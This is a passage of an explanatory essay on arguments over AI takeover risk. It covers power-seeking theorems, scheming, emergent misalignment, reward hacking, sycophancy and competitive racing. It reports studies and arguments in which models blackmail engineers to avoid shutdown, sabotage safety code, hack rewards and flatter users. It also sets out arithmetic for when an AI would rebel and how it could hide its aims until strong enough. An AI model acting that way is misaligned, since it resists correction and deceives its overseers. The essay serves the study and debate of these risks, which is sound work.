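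The theorem assumes that the agent always follows the best possible plan, which no real system does. In a later paper, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the reasoning to many agents that do not act optimally. The assumption about goals is harder to avoid. Treating every shuffle alike is reasonable if we know nothing about what an AI wants, but AI companies do not assign goals at random.

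The theorem is also about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as the clearest way to lose options, and they conclude that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

### Objections from philosophers

Thorstad argues that the counting argument proves too much. Suppose engineers replace the single off state with a place called Dreamland, which the AI can never leave. Dreamland has many states, and in each one the AI does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals would lead the AI to go there. In the toy case, replacing the off state with nine dreams would give twelve end states, and staying awake would be best in only three draws out of twelve.

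If most AIs would choose Dreamland, engineers could easily solve the shutdown problem. But if a sensible AI would regard nine dreams as much the same as being off, the number of end states is not a good guide to what it would choose. A defender of the theorem could answer that the real world offers far more outcomes than any dream, and that people will give AI goals about the real world. This seems right, but it depends on knowing something about the goals, and the theorem was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

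Thorstad's other main objection is to the shuffling. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If someone shuffled the values he gives to these four outcomes, three-quarters of the results would favour a crime, as in the toy case. That doesn't mean he came close to becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and his ability to learn what matters made some of those shuffles far less likely than others. Thorstad thinks the same will be true of a reasonably well-trained AI.

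Gallow makes a related criticism in *Instrumental Divergence*, which asks what decision theory predicts about a superintelligence with randomly selected desires. Gallow finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its desires (as Bostrom expected), and to keep its options open, but doesn't find a general bias towards seeking power. Getting rid of humans might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with. One reader objected that none of Gallow's decision problems includes actions like those on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied that the aim was to prove things about every decision problem, whichever actions it includes.

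*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is the best answer to both Gallow and Thorstad, though it responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). Tarsney drops the discounted rewards of the earlier theorems and allows an agent to rank final outcomes in any way, provided it still maximises its expected utility. Tarsney shows that, on several definitions of power, power is to some degree a convergent goal. This is to be expected, because an agent that can bring about more outcomes is more likely to be able to bring about one it likes.

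Tarsney also proves that the result has limits. Without knowing what an agent wants, one often can't say which of its options gives it more power. A fortune and a seat in parliament are both forms of power, and which is more useful depends on what the owner hopes to do with it. This difficulty shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, because someone who could bring about any outcome would have everything that both the fortune and the seat could provide, whatever their goals. So instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could get close to absolute power, which are the ones people fear, than of agents with ordinary opportunities.

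Tarsney treats the random drawing of goals as a way of expressing ignorance, which partly answers the example of the old lady. The drawing describes a default tendency that training might remove. The argument for a serious danger also requires that developers will find it hard to be confident, before releasing an AI, that training has removed this tendency. Tarsney says it is unclear whether they will. Thorstad thinks a reasonably capable learner would acquire better values than the shuffles suggest. The theorem can't settle the matter because it doesn't model training.

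Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute a different item on Bostrom's list, the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants the wall blue. On their view, she never neglects a goal while she has it.

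This example slightly simplifies one in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic argued that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that she won't get one unless she keeps wanting it. This reply seems convincing for any agent that judges the future by its present goals. If *V*<sub>0</sub> is what the agent values now and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at time *t*, such an agent maximises the expected sum of *V*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>) over all future times. An agent that instead judged each moment by whatever it valued at that moment would maximise the sum of *V*<sub>t</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>), and would have no such reason to keep its goals. But as another participant noted, it would want to switch at once to goals that are very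 easy to achieve, which would make it a poor worker.

Southan agreed in the discussion that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. The paper claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. Southan also found it plausible that AIs will preserve their goals for other reasons, such as a resemblance to humans. So even if the paper is right, it gives LeCun's view limited support, because it would mean that a rational AI could let engineers correct its objective, but not that the AI would let them.

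### From having a reason to acting on it

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to conflate, using the example that nearly everyone has a reason to want more money but very few people rob banks. The first claim is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. The second is that the agent is likely to pursue power. This doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things and won't sacrifice all the others for one. The third is that the agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but Bostrom's definition contains only the first two.

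Whether an AI should attempt a takeover, by its own standard, depends on its chance of success and on how much it could get by cooperating with people. Give a successful takeover a value of 1 and a failed one a value of 0. If cooperation has a value of *c*, an attempt is worth making only if its probability of success is greater than *c*. Suppose the AI that runs the port would handle 95% as many containers under human management as it would if it seized control. It should then rebel only if it is more than 95% sure of winning. An AI that wants to turn galaxies into paperclips would get almost nothing, by its own standard, from the few factories that people would let it run, so even a poor chance could be worth taking, unless it expected better odds later or could get more by trade.

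How much other values change the result depends on their strength and on how much the AI could gain by rebelling. Suppose both AIs also have a mild dislike of harming people, which subtracts 0.1 from the value of any attempt. The port AI would now need a probability of success above 105%, so it would never rebel. The paperclip maximiser has much more to gain, and would hold back only if its chance of success were below about 10%.

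The time horizon matters for the same reason. Seizing power takes time, and an AI that cares only about the next ten minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes ten years to work. LeCun is partly right, then, when he says that the coffee robot loses interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee. His remark is less reassuring about the AI at the port if the managers tell it to maximise traffic for as long as the port exists.

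The chance of success is the factor most likely to change after people build the system. Bostrom warns that an AI might cooperate while that serves its goal, then turn on people when it expects to do better by destroying them. In the arithmetic above, the port AI with no concern for people cooperates when its chance of winning is 20% and rebels when it is 99%, even though its goal hasn't changed. Its managers could therefore watch it behave perfectly for years and still not know what it would do once it was strong enough to win.

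## Does training give AI the values its makers intend?

Like the port's managers, the people who train an AI can reward only its behavior, because that is all they see. Thorstad expects training to leave an AI with much better values than a random draw would. Whether that is right depends on how training works.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights start random. In pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous body of text and scores each prediction by its loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent works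 out how each weight affected the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it.

After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, from a tax guide to a villain's speech. Companies then turn it into an assistant by training it on sample conversations that contain the kind of reply they want. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Where people judge the replies, a second network usually learns to predict their preferences and supplies the rewards. Where a computer can check the work, as in programming, the reward comes from passing tests. Some developers also add a "midtraining" stage soon after pretraining, in which the model trains on documents about how AIs behave.

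Nobody writes a goal directly into a language model. In the coffee-robot debate, LeCun said that engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. They can do this with a language model's reward, but to change what the model pursues, they have to train it further and see what happens.

Training can give an AI a different goal from the one its makers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to run through the levels of a simple video game and collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training levels largely solved the problem.

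Suppose the port AI stops its cranes in every simulated gale. It might care about the crews, it might want its trainers' approval, or it might want only to move containers and have worked out that the trainers will alter any AI that injures people. All three versions earn the same reward. To tell them apart, the trainers would need to test the AI in a situation where it really could take over the port, which they can't safely stage. They can simulate that situation, but the test works only if the AI doesn't recognise the simulation.

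### Evolution, breeding and upbringing

Yudkowsky and Soares think that giving AI the values its makers intend is close to hopeless with present methods. They mainly compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet produced people who use contraception. Evolution also gave people a taste for sweetness, which was a good guide to calories until they learned to make calorie-free sweeteners. On this view, selection acts on behavior, and the motives that happen to produce that behavior can lead to quite different behavior once whoever has them gains more power.

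Yudkowsky and Soares describe three problems. Developers may not be rewarding what they think they are, the rewards may produce motives nobody chose, and a more powerful AI may satisfy those motives in ways nobody foresaw. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly different from ours.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. They point out that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behavior. They think gradient descent is more like a child's learning, and note that someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest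 will very probably condemn it too.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, describes another difference between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow and its good behavior doesn't keep up, as human abilities grew beyond anything evolution had prepared us for. Pope attributes the human leap to people finding ways to pass on knowledge that had mostly been lost when each person died. AI developers already put most of their computing into one big model and keep what it learns, so Pope does not expect a similar leap in AI.

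These are good reasons not to treat human history as a forecast. But they don't remove the problem with the coin, because gradient descent could also adjust every weight in the program that ran to the right. A child in the society that condemns lending may come to believe lending is wrong, or may only learn to keep quiet about it, and a parent who sees only good conduct can't easily tell which.

Selective breeding seems a closer comparison to AI training than evolution does, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has raised it as an objection to the argument from evolution. Breeders choose the trait they want, inspect each litter and correct mistakes, and dogs are generally fond of people. But the dispute is about AI smarter than its makers, and breeders haven't had to manage an animal smarter than themselves.

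Barnett and colleagues also object that nothing could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an AI's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a coworker's homemade cookies might be a plot to poison the office. But people know a lot about why coworkers bake, and nobody selected the coworker from thousands of candidates for seeming harmless. The objection still has some force, because if friendly behavior is nearly worthless as evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares need another reason to think bad motives are likely.

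### Can anyone count the goals?

One reason to doubt that training gives AI the intended values is that an AI might have so many different bad motives. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the possibility of a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for getting power later, for itself or for other AIs. For example, an AI that wants containers moved next year, and knows that it is in training now, might behave well so that training doesn't change that goal.

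In the strict version of the counting argument, a model that isn't scheming needs "fairly specific goals" to earn a high reward. A schemer could have almost any long-run goal, since almost any would give it a reason to behave during training. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore do well, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The strict version is weakest at the last step because it treats all goals as equally likely, much as Turner's theorem treated every shuffle of an agent's rewards alike, but gradient descent doesn't select models at random. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith concedes that this is "not especially principled". It includes no definition of a "way"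 and no method for counting them.

Carlsmith nevertheless estimates a chance of about 25% that a model's good performance would be in substantial part a bid for later power. The estimate is for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat better than humans, and that developers have trained by roughly the standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. It isn't the chance of catastrophe, because a scheming model might fail or never get an opening. It also leaves out another of Carlsmith's worries, that models that merely want a high reward may deceive people to get it.

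Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Their example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer every problem while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways give nonsense on the unseen problems. The same reasoning therefore implies that the network will memorise its examples and learn nothing about addition, but such networks do learn to add.

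Belrose and Pope cite evidence that the bad networks exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on anything new. Many of these lie close to the good network that ordinary training finds, which scored 98.5% on unseen cases in one experiment. Gradient descent is much more likely to find some of the networks that fit than others, and counting the networks doesn't account for this.

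This seems decisive against the strict argument, but it is weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. A network that has memorised its examples fails on new ones, so an ordinary test can catch it. A schemer would pass that test, because its strategy is to pass. The fact that training tends to produce networks that add correctly rather than output nonsense doesn't show whether it tends to produce honest adders or scheming ones.

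Belrose and Pope also argue that a trained network has a collection of habits that different situations set off, and that "goal" is a convenient label for patterns in those habits. They don't think the network contains a slot holding its true goal, with general machinery for pursuing whatever is in the slot. They compare experts who worry about advanced AI to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought natural selection couldn't explain why a frog aims at flies and not at little black dots, since snapping at either fills its stomach equally well. Belrose and Pope think there is no hidden fact to explain, and that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice".

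People who fear scheming worry about a situation the AI has never met, in which it could seize control and get away with it. Belrose and Pope list among the major open questions which of a model's habits will dominate in unfamiliar circumstances. As a reason for hope, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior drastically on a slight sign that it could win. But they only sketch this argument, and it would take experiments to show how far a model's good or bad habits carry over to unfamiliar situations.

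### Bad habits that spread

Betley and colleagues reported the best known of these experiments in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model about other topics, including its wishes and its views on humans and AI. On a chosen set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in which it said AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same faulty code but had the user request it for a security class, so the code alone didn't cause it. The model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would give insecure code to a trusting user.

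Some readers worry because a few thousand examples that had nothing to do with humanity changed a model's apparent attitude towards it. Sceptics answer that the trainers taught the model to betray its users, and it took on the character that goes with betrayal. They add that if training a model in one vice brings out others, the same may be true of virtues. The underlying disagreement is about whether developers can predict what a model will learn from their data.

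Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer the sceptic a little support. They found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. But when they varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, they found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.

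Betley and colleagues chose bad data on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic instead studied reward hacking, a fault that arises in ordinary training. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model documents describing some hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those hacks worked. As it learned to hack, it also behaved worse on tests for quite different kinds of misconduct. When given work on safety-research code, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Ordinary chat-based safety training made it behave well in chat, but much of the misconduct remained in tasks where it acted on its own.

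To remedy this, the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but the other misalignment fell by 75–90%. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues present the technique as a way to train with imperfect rewards, since a model told to misbehave during training behaves better afterwards. An explanation that fits the security-class result is that a model learns to be a rule-breaker when it is rewarded for breaking a rule, but not when it is rewarded for doing what the instructions permit.

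In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got a weaker result when they repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. All four learned to hack when they were told about the hacks but asked not to use them. When the models knew about the hacks only from documents, two of the four learned to hack. The hacking led to other misconduct only inconsistently. In one of the worst cases, a model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but scored 5.5% or less on each of the other five tests of misconduct, for an average of 12.8% across all six. In two models, the documents alone raised misalignment before any hacking began, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their models. In a variant that combined documents and instructions, the largest model came out less misaligned.

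To a sceptic, the effect is real but unreliable, and one line of text removes most of it. A concerned expert points out that the line works only if developers know their tasks can be hacked, and that a model still committing sabotage elsewhere would have passed MacDiarmid and colleagues' chat tests. Someone who expects developers to find such faults before release will side with the sceptic.

### Good habits that spread, sometimes

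*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good character might spread as well. Earlier Claude models sometimes did something seriously wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Anthropic researchers traced this mainly to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chat, so a model acting on its own relied on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. The model behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude.

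They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotage or framing.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
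| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row matters most because its training conversations looked little like the test. In them, the user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the replies also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate went back up to 19%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

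OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much less success. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on the same number about AIs choosing badly, and a third on neither. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad examples did worst. On more realistic tests in which the model acted as an agent, all three had about the same average score. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the copy trained on good ones. The two companies' results don't strictly conflict, since OpenAI used different documents and deliberately left out safety training. But they show that training a model on stories about AIs behaving well is not yet a reliable method.

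*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the coin problem in a language model. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they trained on beforehand. So the same fine-tuning fits more than one set of values, as Carlsmith and Yudkowsky suppose. But developers could also influence which set the model acquired, as Belrose and Pope would hope.

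A sceptic can read *Teaching Claude Why* as normal engineering, in which a company found a fault, worked out the cause and fixed it with a small amount of data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) strengthens that case. In that study, AI agents devised training that reduced ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and the gains carried over to unseen tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

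A concerned expert would focus on the second row of the table and what followed. As Kutasov and colleagues say plainly, training directly on dilemmas like those in the test could lower the measured rate, but it didn't reduce misalignment in the broader audit, so a company that stopped there would have hidden the problem from itself. They also found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what "you" believe, and they don't claim that their methods would stop reward hacking. Whether these results are encouraging depends on whether developers will always have a second test that catches what the first one missed.

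In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, whose team at the same company studies what goes on inside Claude, gave a gloomier summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also expects problems to become harder to catch by reading what models write, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it out.

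Both camps can accept this statement, because it leaves open what a model does in situations its training didn't cover. If the model falls back on the ordinary decency found in most human writing, poor generalisation is only a minor problem. Barnett and colleagues lean towards this view. They describe all the worst conduct that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, cheating and a chatbot's praise of Hitler, as distinctly human and rare. A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a single human who became superintelligent would also be a serious danger, simply by having preferences that other people don't share.

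Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a median human would. But he is still very worried about later models. So people on both sides can agree about every experiment described here and still disagree about how far the results extend to much more capable AI.

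Yudkowsky and Soares think that training methods that work on weak AIs won't extend to powerful ones. Developers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to resist correction, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that can resist. Barnett and colleagues reply that AIs will spend a long time being neither powerless nor unstoppable, and that people will be able to find and fix faults during that time. Microsoft is in a similar position, since nobody can simply switch the company off, but it can't take over the world either. Their reply assumes that the faults will be visible, but a model that behaved well only until it could take control would show its developers few faults to fix.

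### Building the attitude in

Hinton and LeCun would both prefer not to leave an AI's values to whatever training happens to produce. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI something like "maternal instincts". A baby and its mother were the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He expects attempts to keep a superior intelligence submissive to fail, so he wants it to care about people. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

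LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. He wants to hardwire AI so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. The main guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans, along with many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

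Hinton's and LeCun's proposals would produce different AIs. A mother takes scissors away from a toddler even if the toddler objects, and an AI with the maternal instincts Hinton proposes would stop the cranes in a gale even if the managers objected. LeCun's would be closer to the obedient AI, and would need a way to decide what to do when submission and empathy conflicted.

Hinton assumes that people can create lasting care in a machine and direct it at humanity. Mothers are evidence that selection can produce such care, which poses a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares. But parental instinct isn't directed only at children. People also lavish parental affection on puppies, and some prefer them to children. An AI with a similarly imprecise instinct might prefer to look after something other than us. Anthropic and OpenAI made modest attempts to instil a good character using documents and stories,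 which worked in some tests and not in others.

LeCun's plan would still require training. A planner can follow the rule "don't run people over" only if some part of it recognises people and predicts collisions, and empathy would require a part that recognises suffering. Nobody knows how to write such parts by hand, so engineers would have to train them, and it would again be uncertain whether the parts had learned what their makers meant.

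Belrose and Pope describe a hypothetical hospital system that asks a language model for many treatment plans, uses a trained classifier to estimate each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick something absurd, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They find this reassuring because the system doesn't blackmail the administrators or hack its own scores. But the example also shows the difficulty of relying on learned guardrails, since the chosen plan satisfies the classifier while leaving patients without the surgery they need.

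Belrose and Pope's view of goals is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's design, which requires objectives that engineers can set separately from the machinery that pursues them. Belrose and Pope doubt that training alone will produce this separation, because a system ready to pursue any goal must carry knowledge that is useless for the goal it has, and a network trained as a whole for its task generally performs better. Engineers could still build the separation in, but this would put their company at a disadvantage that a competitor could avoid.

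## Do competition and profit favour AI that serves people?

A company that gives up some performance for safety may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, but it may also win customers who want to avoid accidents, such as a port that uses AI to move containers. People who agree about how training works can still disagree about which effect is stronger.

### Buyers, regulators and time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but left people in charge.

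Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations try a new system where mistakes do little harm before they trust it with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner shuts it down and its maker has to redesign it, so it never gets to make important decisions. They expect market forces to do the most to keep badly controlled AI out of important uses, because it makes too many errors to be worth buying.

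But buyers can't always judge safety, and companies can profit from carelessness when other people bear the harm. Companies neglected safety in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation for these reasons. Inspections, standards and liability (having to pay for the harm one causes) ended this neglect by making it expensive for the companies themselves. Self-driving cars are a recent example. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results, which is plausible, but three companies are a very small sample.

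They also expect adoption to be slow enough for buyers and regulators to react. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions cautious. Even without safety worries, organisations take time to change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

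Finally, they think people will keep control, because they doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. Operators can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, restrict what it can reach and install automatic cut-offs. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that markets always work. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept that neither customers nor regulators did much about the harms people attribute to social media feeds. When a faulty car causes a crash, investigators can usually trace the crash to the fault, but researchers still disagree about what the feeds did. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars in this respect and others to resemble social media.

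### The reply from the AI Futures Project

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis tools, doctors started using chatbots, and one study found that 76% of them had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. After an untested update, the AI built into the social network X called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote violent sexual fantasies about its company's chief executive. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

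These are good examples of fast adoption, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still decides how to treat the patient. The two sides may also be giving too much attention to the speed of ordinary adoption, since near-term economic effects turned out to explain little of the disagreement when opponents later worked together for eight weeks.

The AI Futures Project makes a stronger point when it argues that the adopters that matter are AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model to help build the next one without first having to persuade an outside body such as a hospital board. The project expects this to become a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years and to lead to AI so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about its limits no longer hold.

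The project accepts that monitoring and restricted access can work on AI near the human level. For much more capable AI, it prefers a comparison with the CIA, which no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. The project thinks people will likewise need AI that doesn't want to defeat its controls.

This dispute about markets therefore depends heavily on a prediction about how capable AI will become, and the two teams' later joint statement didn't resolve it. A trial in a shop would expose a robot that steals paperclips, but not an AI that hides its aims during the trial. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AIs to catch it. That answer is much more convincing if those other AIs are about as capable as the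 model they are checking.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan limit their own argument by noting that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganising a company. The same seems true of AI that acts on its own, since Hugging Face had not adopted the OpenAI agents that attacked it. Kapoor and Narayanan propose building resilience, such as by helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix their weaknesses, but they call the American government's record on this "underwhelming".

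### When users preferred flattery

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, showed the limits of relying on customer approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

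OpenAI did not intend to make the model flatter users. The update made several changes, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts and released the update.

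OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. Users had complained, and OpenAI was monitoring their feedback, among other things. An optimist can fairly say that the company found a fault in a product with 500 million weekly users and withdrew the faulty version within days, without an order from a regulator.

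But customers' approval had also helped to produce the fault and get it released. Customers caught it because it was blatant. If the model had been only a little too agreeable, users might have kept liking it, and any harm might have been as hard to trace as the harm from social media. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help users who come to regret being flattered, but it would do less for those who never learn that the advice was bad.

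### Racing

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) starts from the incentives that reassure Narayanan and Kapoor, which come from customers, liability and regulation. It argues that these incentives appear weaker for AI companies than for most others, and that competition can weaken them further by rewarding speed.

Two companies might each want to test a new model for six months. But if either expects the other to release after one month, it may lose its customers by waiting. So both release after one month, although each would have preferred that both wait six. Coxon attributed similar reasoning to people at Anthropic, and this reasoning is why Amodei wants companies and countries to slow down together.

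Governments can get into the same position. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country makes itself secure by dropping safety rules to beat its rival to AI.

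Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to race, because an accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, which a public backlash held back in many places. They also point out that American state legislators introduced 700 bills on AI in 2024. Their argument about accidents is reasonable for a faulty medical device, but it applies much less well to an AI that copies itself across the internet, since most of the victims could live in other countries.

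When companies race to release AI, they have less time to find and fix its faults. This makes them more likely to release AI with whatever attitude toward people its training happened to produce, though the race itself doesn't give AI any particular attitude.

### Selection

LeCun and Zador saw no reason for AI to have a survival instinct, because it had never gone through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition now puts AI through a similar process. Selection requires only that things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how widely they spread. Companies build many AI systems, base new ones on those that did well and abandon the rest.

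*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, says that this process often favours "selfish" traits, meaning those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can be selfish in this sense without having a selfish motive. For example, an AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent successor counts as selfish if people find the successor harder to understand.

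One company's AI for scheduling work at a port might ask a manager to approve every change, while a competitor's AI makes changes without asking. The second moves more containers, so ports that use it can charge less, and other ports switch to it to keep their customers. After a few years, hardly any port uses an AI that asks for approval, though no manager wanted to give up control.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They say that if a person has to approve every decision, either the person starts approving them without checking or the product loses to a less safe one. They expect lighter methods, such as monitoring and automatic cut-offs, to survive because these cost less. Selection can also favour docile AI, as breeding favoured docile dogs, but only if buyers notice how much influence they are giving up and care enough to pay for a slower product.

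### Losing leverage

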